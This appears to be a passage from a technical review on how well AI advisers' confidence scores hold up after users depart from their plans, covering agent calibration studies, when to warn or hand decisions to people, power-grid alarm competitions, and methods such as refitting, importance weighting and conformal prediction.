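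The same study found that the effect on confidence depends on the kind of tool. It compared an agent's average confidence on questions the agent got wrong in every setup. On one question set, confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after the agent learned to search the web. On a set of competition maths problems, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 after the agent learned to run code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search returns plausible text whether or not it contains the answer. If they are right, an agent could also become more confident after reading the results of a user's badly chosen search. An evaluator should therefore test deviations separately for each type of tool.

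On the same hard competition problems, confidence training reduced the code-using agent's ECE only from 0.69 to 0.57, so its confidence was still poorly calibrated.

### Predicting the outcome of a whole episode

These agents stated their confidence in an answer or a current hypothesis, but an adviser often has to say whether a whole job will succeed, which depends on steps not yet taken. Hathidara (2026), *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state their confidence in eventual success at every step of text-based household tasks, text adventures and simulated online shopping. The reward again used the Brier score, but compared the confidence with whether the whole episode succeeded. No people took part.

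Hathidara first used recorded episodes from the untrained agent, one per task, to measure how often a step from a successful episode has higher confidence than a step from a failed one. Guessing would score 50%. In the household tasks, training raised the score from 52% to 68%. But a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 79%, because successful and failed episodes tend to differ in length. An agent may therefore score high on recorded episodes with little ability to judge how an attempt is going.

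In the second experiment, the agent learned from six of its own live attempts at each task. Across four versions of the reward, its ECE in the household tasks fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. An agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format showed no such improvement.

Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 6% confidence at every step would have had an ECE near zero. The agent also got somewhat better at identifying steps likely to lead to success. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

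Hathidara then separated two abilities that a combined score mixes. The trained agents recognised earlier which tasks they were likely to fail. But in the household tasks, they did not clearly improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In the text adventures, they improved somewhat at this in the first few steps, but a control experiment could not establish that the confidence reward had caused the improvement.

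After a user deviates from the plan, an agent needs to distinguish that attempt from other attempts at the same job. Suppose a job succeeds 80% of the time if the user follows the agent's plan and 40% of the time after a particular wrong step. An agent that has only learned how hard the job is will report 80% confidence in both cases. A test set with one attempt per job can't reveal this problem. The evaluator needs several attempts at each job, some with the user's deviation and some without, and should compare the agent's confidence at the same step.

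The learned base rate is another risk. It reflects how often the agent succeeds alone, so it will be wrong for users who succeed at a different rate with the agent's help.

### High confidence at the moment of capture

An agent's confidence can also be much less reliable at decisive moments than on average. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this with a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, a language model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The models were standard commercial ones with no training on this game, and their opponent was a simple fixed program.

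The main model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, captured 62 pieces that it considered at least 50% likely to be royal, and it was right once. A calibrated model would have been right at least 31 times. Four other setups, using three other models, were right more often, from 2 of 14 captures to 4 of 8, but these samples are too small to rank the setups reliably.

It may have been impossible to do well at finding the royal piece. None of the predictors that Joshi tried, including a hand-built tracker, reliably beat assigning every piece the same chance. Flash-Lite's fault was therefore its overconfidence, not its failure to find the piece. With ten pieces left, it should have given each a chance of around 10%, but it often gave one more than 50%.

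Captures are also an unusual sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent is hiding. Once transfers had become possible, Flash-Lite's probabilities were also worse than an equal guess over all turns, but by much less than at captures. An evaluator should therefore check confidence separately at the steps where the agent would recommend an action with serious or irreversible consequences. Success rates won't reveal the problem, because an agent can succeed even when its probabilities are wrong. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a piece no chance of being royal, captured it for ordinary tactical reasons and won.

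### Continuing from someone else's steps

When a user rewrites part of an agent's plan, the agent has to continue from text it would not have produced. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found three experiments that resemble this situation. In all three, models wrote the inserted steps, and the results are about accuracy or choice of action, not calibration.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight models that had learned from problems with checkable answers or from the output of other such models. They took problems that every model could reliably solve, cut off each model's reasoning partway, and inserted a passage from the same model's reasoning about a different problem. The models reached the right answer in only 74.9% of maths cases. The strongest model on ordinary maths tests recovered 33.4% of the time, while one of the weaker ones recovered 98.4%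 of the time. Good results on uninterrupted reasoning therefore don't show that a model can recover from an interruption.

Correct steps from a stronger model did not help much either. In the main comparison, no model starting from such steps solved more than 9.2% of the maths problems that the weaker models could rarely or never solve alone. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports more benefit from another model's partial reasoning, especially when the receiving model could continue reasoning rather than having to answer at once. The benefit depended on the type of task and on how capable the receiving model was.

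Inserted text can also change which action an agent is likely to take next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The agent gave the action that matched the inserted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the action that matched the prompt only 13% to 17%. A high action probability after a user edits the plan may therefore mean only that the agent is following the edit.

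A developer could turn Li and Goyal's method into a calibration test with little extra work. The developer would record the agent's confidence just before and just after the inserted steps, then have it complete the task perhaps 50 times from the point just after them. If its confidence after the insertion is 90% and it succeeds in 30 of the 50 runs, its confidence at that point is about 30 percentage points too high. The inserted steps should come from real users' edits where possible, because a passage about an unrelated problem is a much stranger interruption than most people would make.

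## Warn the person or hand over the decision

Logs and replays show how wrong an adviser's confidence scores are on average, but the person needs to know whether the current score is wrong before the outcome is known. The adviser can't check this directly, so it has to use a signal that it can compute in the current state and that tends to be high where its scores are poor. When the signal passes a threshold, the adviser can show a warning or hand over the decision, leaving the person to choose without a recommendation.

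### Signals available at run time

One signal of an unfamiliar state is disagreement between several networks, which developers can also use to measure how familiar the states in a log are. Where training data are plentiful, the networks learn similar values. Where data are scarce, their different random starting points tend to lead to different values, so disagreement identifies states with too little data to determine the score. It misses errors that the networks share, even if each was trained separately. KataGo and Leela Zero are different programs, but both misjudged rings of stones, so an ensemble of the two could have given a lost position a confident score with little disagreement.

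A novelty detector measures how closely the state resembles the training states, without using the score. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to map familiar states into a small sphere and flags any state that lands far from the centre. This fails when the adviser's inputs leave out whatever makes the state unusual. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. If the car's inputs don't distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles, the scene looks familiar and the car confidently drives on. Novelty detectors also raise false alarms in states that are new but accurately scored, as most of the rare hero teams seem to have been.

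An adviser that searches ahead can also compare its quick estimate with deeper ones. The network scores the current state directly, then the states one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. If the value function and the model of the environment were perfect, these estimates would agree. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard deviation of these estimates to measure the system's epistemic uncertainty. In the two-move example, the network gave 0.55 after the wrong reply, when the true chance was 0.30. If deeper estimates came to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.30, the standard deviation of the four would be about 0.10.

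Filos and colleagues tested this on an agent that had learned five video games from its own practice, with no people involved. The disagreement was low on training levels and higher on new ones, and disagreement on the new levels fell as the number of training levels grew. These are averages over whole levels, so they don't show how reliably the signal identifies individual wrong scores. The signal also depends on the search reaching states that the network scores more accurately than the current one. In the ring positions, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, so the quick and deep estimates would have agreed for most of the game.

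### Ask for help where results vary most

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of the return, the total reward from the current state onwards. Their agent asks an expert for the next action when the variance is above a threshold. Variance can be written as

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

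Many learning methods already estimate the expected return, Q. Singi and colleagues add a second estimate, M, for the expected squared return. The return from this step is r + γR′, where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount and R′ is the return from the next state. Squaring this gives a recursion like the one for ordinary values:

M(s, a) = r² + 2γr E[Q(s′, a′)] + γ² E[M(s′, a′)]

(The version printed in the paper lacks the r in the middle term.) Suppose half the attempts from a square end with a return of 10 and half with 0. Then Q is 5, M is 50 and the variance is 50 − 25 = 25. One step earlier, with a reward of −1 for the move and no discounting, Q is 4 and M is 1 − 10 + 50 = 41. The variance is still 41 − 16 = 25, because a fixed reward adds no uncertainty.

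The agent learned small maze tasks from its own practice, and the expert was a program that always gave good advice. In a maze with traps, four of the five states with the highest estimated variance were among the true top five. In a maze with a risky shortcut, only one of the five was. The comparison agent learned when to ask by calling the expert about 70,000 times during training. It did no better than the variance-based agent in the trap maze but earned more reward in the shortcut maze, because it had learned to head for places where the expert would help. The variance-based agent avoided the shortcut because it planned its route as if no help would come.

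Return variance is of little use for an adviser that predicts wins and losses, because it can be calculated from the score alone. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, then R² equals R, so M equals Q and the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning. When KataGo wrongly predicted a 99.5% chance of winning, the implied variance was only about 0.005, while a perfectly understood even position has the maximum variance of 0.25. The method finds states where luck or a hidden detail can change the result, but in unfamiliar states the variance estimate may be as wrong as the score.

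### Learn the blind spots from feedback

If the adviser's inputs don't show the danger, someone who can see it has to point it out. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train an agent in a simulator, then collect feedback from an oracle, a source of correct answers with access to the details the agent lacks. A separate classifier learns from this feedback which states are likely to be blind spots. One report of a bad action proves that a state is a blind spot, but even many reports of acceptable actions don't prove it safe, because a dangerous state may look the same to the agent as a safe one.

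In one experiment, a simulated bird had to fly lower near copper pipes than near steel ones, but the agent couldn't see the material. The oracle was another program, and in the results below it objected only to serious mistakes:

| When the agent asks for help | Average reward | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Classifier trained on corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, every difference counted as an error | −186 | 23% |
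| Classifier trained on demonstrations, harmless differences removed | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking for help and always asking, while asking at only 14% of steps. Demonstrations worked less well because a good player avoids the states where the agent gets into trouble. Removing the harmless differences left so few warnings that the agent did worse than it did without any help.

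A log of users' deviations, like the unreviewed demonstrations, records where people chose differently but not whether the recommendation was bad. A developer would do better to have experts review the adviser's own choices, especially in states that users create. The adviser would still be self-trained, but its warnings would depend on human feedback.

### Alarms in the 2021 power-grid competition

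Power-grid control has gone furthest in making warnings part of an agent's task. When a transmission line carries too much current for too long, it disconnects and its load moves to other lines, which may then fail and cause a blackout. Human operators often rely on experience to prevent this, because simulating the options takes too long (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions for agents that could assist operators.

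*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition, which required agents to warn of their own failures. Each agent ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a line for two to eight hours. The agent could raise an alarm for one of three regions. Each alarm used 1 unit of an attention budget that recovered by 1.5 a day and never exceeded 3, so an agent that raised alarms too freely would have none left when it needed one.

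If the grid survived the week, the agent received the full 100 alarm points. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points. For a valid alarm raised t minutes before the blackout, the score was

100 × [1 − ((t − 35)/25)²] × F

where F was 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. The scores reported for individual weeks fit this formula, although the one printed in the paper lacks the square. The best time for an alarm was 35 minutes ahead. Ten minutes was too late for an operator to study the problem, and more than an hour was too vague. Alarm points made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid determined the rest.

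The winner, Xd_silly, combined a neural network with simulation. The network predicted how actions would affect the lines, and the agent searched for sequences of up to four actions. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an existing overload. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, used rules and simulation to choose from a list of useful actions, without planning ahead. It raised alarms when lines were overloaded or disconnected, and also used a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, with a threshold of 70%. Both agents used actions learned by an earlier winner, so neither was purely self-trained.

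| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms that named the right region | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Xd_silly raised roughly 80 alarms, or 0.63 a day, and gave valid warning of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the agent could have solved a serious problem after raising them. Of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, six had an alarm ten minutes ahead, which was just too late, and one had its last alarm 75 minutes ahead. The late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line.

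Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acted, the rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 monthly scenarios. With a more capable agent, it succeeded in only 10, because it used alarms on problems that the agent then solved. Simulating possible line losses in advance raised the figures to 21 and 13. An alarm that works well for a weak system may therefore do much worse for a strong one, whose remaining failures are harder to predict.

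No operators took part in the competition. The budget formula represented the operator's attention, and the agent kept control after an alarm. The competition measured whether warnings came in time, but not whether a person could have used them to prevent a blackout.

### Grid assistants since the competition

Later work replaced rules with learned failure predictors. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected about 40,000 failures from three agents. One agent never acted, and the other two combined learned actions with rules. The best predictor distinguished failure from survival in 87% of test cases and did equally well on grid data held back for validation. But 25 minutes before a failure, it predicted survival in 38% of cases.

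Half of the test cases were failures, a far higher share than an operator would see. If only one in 100 of the moments the predictor checks came before a failure, and it was right 87% of the time both for those moments and for the rest, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Some failures also leave almost no time for a warning. In 4,057 of the 39,635 cases, the opponent cut a line whose loss made a blackout certain within 15 minutes. A useful alarm would have had to come before the attack, when nothing was wrong yet.

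Other designs leave every decision with the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line, and mentions alerts for recommended actions that have not come up before. These alerts flag unfamiliar actions, but after an operator departs from the advice, the grid may be in an unfamiliar state even when the recommended action is ordinary. Developers of agents based on AlphaZero, as in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), could also display the difference between the agent's quick estimates and the results of deeper search.

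### When to yield control in unfamiliar environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), a novice that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones. At every step, either the novice or an expert acts, and each step by the expert carries a penalty. The experts are programs, and the novice has no contact with them before the test.

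No method was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the novice's action probabilities beat the Deep SVDD novelty detector in 10 of 19 environments. Developers should therefore compare any warning signal with random warnings at the same rate, since a signal that does no better isn't worth showing to users.

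Danesh and colleagues didn't have access to the expert when tuning the thresholds, so they simulated the test on the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained copy of the novice stood in for the novice, and the real novice stood in for the expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. Handover rules trained directly on the test tasks with the real expert did substantially better in 10 environments, which shows there is still much room for improvement. Those rules usually worked best when they used the raw observations as well as the novice's internal signals, which suggests that a system trained only to act may not learn much about when it needs help.

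### Action probabilities over many options

A threshold such as "ask a person when confidence is below 50%" makes no sense if the confidence score is an action probability. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, Paul (2026) trained two controllers that choose how to set up a language model for each task, including the prompt style and the number of checks. The controllers learned from the results of their own episodes, without human users. Their success rates were 64% and 58%, but both had a mean confidence of 0.14%, and the expected calibration error was 0.607.

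The controllers had 729 options and too little training to prefer any of them strongly. If all the options are equally probable, each gets 1/729, or about 0.14%. An option ten times as probable as each of the others would get only 1.4%. To reach 50%, it would have to be 728 times as probable as each of them. With the 50% threshold, a person would have to take over nearly every episode, including the majority that succeed.

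The action probabilities in YRC-Bench were more useful because Danesh and colleagues used them only to rank states. They set the cut-off at a percentile of the novice's scores and chose that percentile based on results, so the absolute level of the scores didn't matter. Paul suggests rescaling the probabilities, or using the gap between the estimated values of the two best options, but has not tested either. The gap may not work well for an adviser, because when two winning moves are equally good, the gap is zero but the person needs no warning.

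### Set the threshold from the costs

Let p be the chance of failure, C the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a missed failure. If a warning always prevents the failure, raising an alarm costs (1 − p)C on average and staying silent costs pL. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed failure costs 19, the adviser should raise an alarm whenever the chance of failure is above 5%. But a warned person may not be able to prevent the failure. If they succeed with probability h, the threshold becomes

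p > C / (C + hL)

With the same costs, this rises from 9.5% when h is 0.5 to 34% when h is 0.1, because there is less reason to interrupt a person who can do less about a failure.

These formulas need a calibrated chance of failure, which a standard deviation or a novelty score isn't. For such signals, the developer can try several cut-offs on a log. Suppose 40 of 1,000 logged cases failed:

| Cut-off | Failures caught | False alarms | Total cost, h = 1 | Total cost, h = 0.5 | Total cost, h = 0.1 |
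|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| High | 16 | 14 | 470 | 622 | 744 |
| Medium | 28 | 72 | 300 | 566 | 779 |
| Low | 36 | 264 | 340 | 682 | 956 |

The medium cut-off is best if people can prevent all or half of the failures they are warned about. If they can prevent only one in ten, the medium cut-off is worse than having no alarms, and the high cut-off is only slightly better. The developer should choose the cut-off on one part of the log and test it on another, since the cut-off that does best on the first part will look better there than it really is.

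Users' limited attention raises the threshold further. If they can deal with only 50 alarms per 1,000 cases, the medium cut-off produces too many (100), whatever the formula gives. Each false alarm also does more harm than the last, because people start to ignore alarms.

### Whether the person can rescue the situation

The person who receives the warning may have caused the unfamiliar state by making a mistake. Someone who has just misplayed a position may understand it less well than the program does. Marot and colleagues describe a related problem in control rooms, where operators who have long relied on automation lose track of the system and don't know what is wrong when they suddenly have to intervene.

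Theory doesn't remove this difficulty. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, prove that an agent can ask a mentor for help less and less often and still come to perform nearly as well as the mentor, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. It also compares the agent only with the mentor, so if the mentor plays badly, the agent could meet the guarantee and still play badly.

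An inaccurate score is therefore not enough reason to hand over the decision. In the example with 1,000 episodes, the program won 66% of its replays after two or more deviations, while users who continued with its advice won 46%. Its score of 75% was too high, but it still played much better than the users, and withdrawing its advice would probably have made their results worse. It should correct or hide the score and keep recommending moves. In the ring positions, handing over would probably have been better, since even a near-beginner might have found the saving move.

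The person may also have deviated because they have information the program lacks, as a doctor might. In that case, they are the right person to continue. If the person is tired or lacks the expertise, the warning could go to a colleague instead. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that systems should consider operators' current workload when assigning reviews.

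To find out which response works, a developer can randomly assign low-risk cases above the alarm threshold to no warning, a warning with continued advice, or a handover to someone else. The differences in success rates show how many failures each response prevents, which determines the value of h to use in the threshold.

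## Correct the score for the people who will use it

If an adviser's moves are still better than its user's, a developer can correct only the score displayed beside the advice. The adviser still chooses moves using its original values, so an error in the correction can't change what it recommends. The simplest correction needs only a log of users' results. More demanding corrections require information about how future cases will differ from those in the log, or about who the user is.

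### Refit the score on users' results

To refit a score, the developer works out how often users succeeded at each value of the score and displays that frequency instead. If users won 58% of the games that the adviser scored at 75%, the display shows 58% in place of 75%. The refit corrects the estimation error and the continuation mismatch together, so the developer doesn't need to know how much each contributed.

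Chess shows how much it matters whose games the developer uses. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, does not train by AlphaZero's self-play cycle, but it converts its evaluations into winning chances using only games between engines. As the Stockfish project explains, an evaluation of +1 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. With c for the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, the conversion is

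P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((100 − c) / 19.9))

The 19.9 comes from a refit on two million engine games, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). It applies when the pieces on the board are worth 58 points, compared with 78 at the start of a game. Replacing c with −c gives the chance of losing, and the rest is the chance of a draw.

The chess site Lichess shows its users a different conversion of Stockfish's evaluations, based on human games. Lichess gives a formula that simplifies to

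Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 c))

The two players' percentages always add up to 100, which leaves no room for draws. They should therefore be compared with Stockfish's expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. At +1, Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning and a nearly 50% chance of drawing, for an expected score of 75%. The Lichess formula gives 59%. Someone who compared that 59% with Stockfish's 50% chance of winning would wrongly conclude that people use an advantage better than the engine does.

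| Evaluation | Stockfish wins | Stockfish's expected score | Lichess Win% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| +1 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| +2 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 67.6% |

At +2, the engine almost never fails to win, while strong human players still lose a good deal of their advantage.

Even the Lichess curve describes only some of the site's users. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) started from the 87 million games played on the site in June 2022. It kept games of at least eight minutes in which both players were rated 2300 or more, and dropped those that ended because a player ran out of time, which left 75,000 data points. Weaker players convert winning positions less reliably, so the curve probably still overstates a beginner's advantage. The players also played without an engine's help, so an adviser would need a third curve, fitted to games in which people took its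 advice.

A refit also goes out of date when the scale of the score changes. A few months after the games used to fit the Lichess curve were played, Stockfish 15.1 introduced the present meaning of +1, which made its evaluations somewhat smaller. Stockfish's refit of September 2026 made them larger again, so a position that used to show +0.78 now shows about +1. The Lichess formula's estimate for that position would rise from 57.1% to 59.1% with no change on the board. Some of the gap between 75% and 59% may therefore come from these changes of scale and not from human mistakes. A developer should recheck the refit after each update.

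A developer can fit a smooth curve, as both chess projects do, or divide the scores into bins and display each bin's success rate. A curve with one or two parameters needs less data, but it will be wrong if the true relation has a different shape. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that bins, unlike such curves, can come with a calibration guarantee that holds whatever the data look like. On a continuous scale, an exact score such as 0.7342 may never occur twice, so the data alone can't show its success rate. The guarantee takes a lot of data. By a standard bound, ten bins need about 1,200 independent cases each for a 95% chance that all ten displayed rates are within 5 percentage points of the truth.

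A refit score is correct only on average across all cases with the same original score. In the earlier log of 1,000 episodes, suppose that every score after a deviation was 75% and that no other cases had that score. Users succeeded in 116 of the 200 cases after a deviation, so if the refit used only the score, users would see 58%. That is 4 points too low after one deviation and 12 points too high after two or more. If each group were refit separately, users would see 62% and 46%, although the second figure rests on only 50 cases and could easily be off by 7 points.

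### Reweight old cases to match new ones

Before launch, a developer may have many old cases with known outcomes but none from the people who will use the adviser. If the new users differ mainly in the states they reach, the developer can give more weight to the old cases that will be more common in deployment. This is importance weighting, and the weight of a case in state x is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

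Here p(x) is the state's share of the old cases and q(x) is its share of the new ones. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) shows that a refit on old cases with these weights has the same expected error as a refit on new cases if two conditions hold.

Suppose an adviser gave 1,000 old positions a score of 75%, and the program then played each one out against itself. It won 78% of the 900 familiar positions and 48% of the 100 unusual ones, or 75% overall. The new users will depart from the advice more often, so unusual positions will make up 40% of their cases.

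| Positions | Old share | New share | Weight | Program's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 78% |
| Unusual | 10% | 40% | 4 | 48% |

The reweighted success rate is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 48% = 66%, so the 75% is 9 points too high for the positions these users will reach.

The reweighted figure is less precise, because a tenth of the cases now carries 40% of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

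(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²) = 500

The 1,000 weighted cases are worth about as much as 500 unweighted ones.

Reweighting the old cases requires **overlap**, meaning that every kind of state in deployment also appears among them. If 5% of the new states never occurred before, there are no old cases to give extra weight to, and the success rate in those states could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall success rate could then be anywhere in a range 5 percentage points wide, even with unlimited old data.

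**Unchanged outcomes.** The chance of success in each state must also stay the same, so q(y | x) = p(y | x), where y is the outcome. Changing the continuation policy breaks this condition. In the example, the program finished all the old games. If the new users finish theirs, they might win 70% of the familiar positions and 36% of the unusual ones, or 56% overall. The reweighted 66% would then be 10 points too high. Better weights or more old cases would not help, because none of the old outcomes came from these users' play. The condition also fails, though less badly, when the old cases come from people who followed the advice more often than the new users will.

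Importance weighting suits scores that don't depend on later decisions, such as the diagnostic agent LA-CDM's confidence in its current hypothesis. Even for these scores, the condition can fail. If clinicians order a test because a patient looks very ill, and the file doesn't mention this, two patients with identical files can have different chances of each disease.

The developer rarely knows p(x) and q(x), but can estimate their ratio without any new outcomes by training a classifier to tell old states from new ones. If the classifier learned from equal numbers of both and gives a state probability h of being new, the state's weight is h/(1 − h). An unusual position in the example has h = 0.8, which gives the weight of 4. The weight is 9 at h = 0.90 and 19 at h = 0.95, so small errors in h matter a lot near 1. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate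 Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore assume an upper limit on the weights. They also train the network to represent old and new cases similarly, which keeps the weights small. This training is risky for an adviser, because the network may learn to ignore the feature that makes a position unfamiliar and hard to score.

Refitting on old cases without weights can do harm. Pampari and Ermon constructed an example in which they refitted a classifier on old data. Among the cases it then scored between 70% and 80%, the share of positives matched the scores in the old data, but nearly all were positive in the new data. The refitted scores could be further from the truth than the original ones. The classifier had learned from artificial labelled data, and the example involved no self-play or human users.

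### Give a range instead of a probability

Conformal prediction uses a system's past errors to calculate a range that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Suppose an adviser predicts the final margin of a Go game, and the developer has recorded its errors in 99 past games. The 90th smallest error is 12 points. When the adviser next predicts a win by 8 points, it displays a range from a loss by 4 to a win by 20. If the new game is the same kind of game as the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, old and new. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the smallest 90, which means it is no larger than 12 points. This holds even if the adviser predicts badly, though the range will be wider.

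The method is much less useful for predicting a win or a loss, where the only possible answers are "win", "loss" and "either". Gupta and colleagues point out that if every case is a coin flip, a system with 90% coverage has to answer "either" at least 80% of the time.

The guarantee fails when people's choices lead to different kinds of cases from the old ones. The developer can restore it by weighting the past errors, again by how much more common each case has become. When a new policy chooses the actions, the weight for action a in state s is

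w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

where d is how often the state comes up and π is how often the policy chooses the action there. If a state becomes twice as common and people choose an action in it three times as often, errors after that action count six times. The 90% limit is then the point in the ordered errors below which 90% of the weight lies. The new case also gets its own weight, placed at an infinitely large error. If that one weight exceeds 10% of the total, the range becomes infinite, which tells the user that the old cases contain too little evidence about this one.

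Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this on a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see after the arm moves. The model had learned from recorded robot data, not self-play, and no people used its predictions. From 192 recorded movements, Mittal and Gupta drew old samples that favoured small movements and new samples that favoured large ones, on which the model made bigger errors. They did this at four strengths, with 500 old cases each time and a target of 90% coverage:

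| Difference between old and new samples | Coverage without weights | Coverage with learned weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Total variation distance measures the difference between the two samples as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. When this distance was greatest, the unweighted ranges contained the truth only 55% of the time. Weights from a classifier raised this to about 91% without changing the model.

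The drawback is the effective sample of 73 in the last column, which makes the result depend heavily on which old cases the developer happens to have. The coverage figures are averages over 50 repetitions, but a developer usually gets only one calibration. The spread between repetitions implies that coverage from a single calibration would typically differ from the average by about 5 points, compared with 1.6 points when the samples do not differ.

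Limiting the largest weights can increase the effective sample size but reduce coverage. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5, the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125, but coverage fell from 90.9% to 83.8%. The capped weights represent a group of cases with fewer large movements than the real one. Under their theory, coverage is at least the target minus the total variation distance between the reweighted cases and the real new ones. That distance was 0.9% with the learned weights and 18.7% with the capped ones.

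This was a favourable test. The old and new samples came from the same 192 movements, so overlap was certain and each movement had the same outcome in both. The samples differed only in the size of the movements, which was exactly the feature the classifier used. In a real deployment, the developer would have to guess which features matter.

The guarantee also covers only the next step, and only on average. If a fifth of the states are unfamiliar, an adviser could reach 90% by covering every familiar state and only half of the unfamiliar ones. A power-grid adviser can use the method well to give a range for the load on a line five minutes after an operator's action, because the current follows the same physics whoever chose the action. Weights for the next action are not enough to predict whether the grid will survive the week, because that depends on the operator's later decisions.

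### Make the score depend on the person

Two users in the same position can have very different chances, and the simplest way to account for this is to use their ratings. The rating setting in Lc0, the Leela chess engine, uses ratings for fast games, plus 50 points for every doubling of the thinking time. However, it doesn't weaken the search, so if a position is winning only because of a long combination that the user would never find, the engine will still find it and score the position accordingly. The setting can also use the rating difference in the search, which may change the recommended moves. A developer who wants to correct only the score has to keep the adjustment out of the search.

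A user's own history can reveal more than a rating. Segan and colleagues added it to their human-trained model of Heroes of the Storm drafts. With W for the old prediction from the heroes alone, the new prediction is roughly

logit P(win) = 1.01 logit W + 4.34 (S_own − S_opponents)

where S adds up how much better or worse each player on a team should do with their hero than an average player would. There is also a small term for ratings. If the heroes alone give a team a 50% chance and its players should together do 7 points worse than their opponents, the prediction falls to about 42%. Experienced players do about that much worse than expected when they take a hero they have never played.

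The model's accuracy at predicting winners rose from 57.2% to 62.7% on 84,658 games from a later version of the game, none of which were used to build the model. During development, the largest single gain came from adding how often each player had used their hero, before adding any of their results. Adding only the players' ratings to the original model raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, partly because the game already matches teams with similar ratings.

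**Short records.** A player who wins 9 of 10 games with a hero has probably been lucky. Segan and colleagues found that a simple rule described how much of a player's record carries over to the next game:

weight = games / (games + 180)

After 80 games the weight is 0.31, so a player who has done 12 points better than expected should do about 3.7 points better in the next game. Real players with such records did 3.8 points better. An adviser's developer can use the same kind of rule to correct the score for a user who wins less often than the score predicts, but has to estimate a new constant to replace 180. For wins and losses, the constant is roughly 0.25/τ², where τ is the standard deviation of true ability between users. If τ is 10 points instead of about 4, the constant is only 25, and the developer can rely on a much shorter record.

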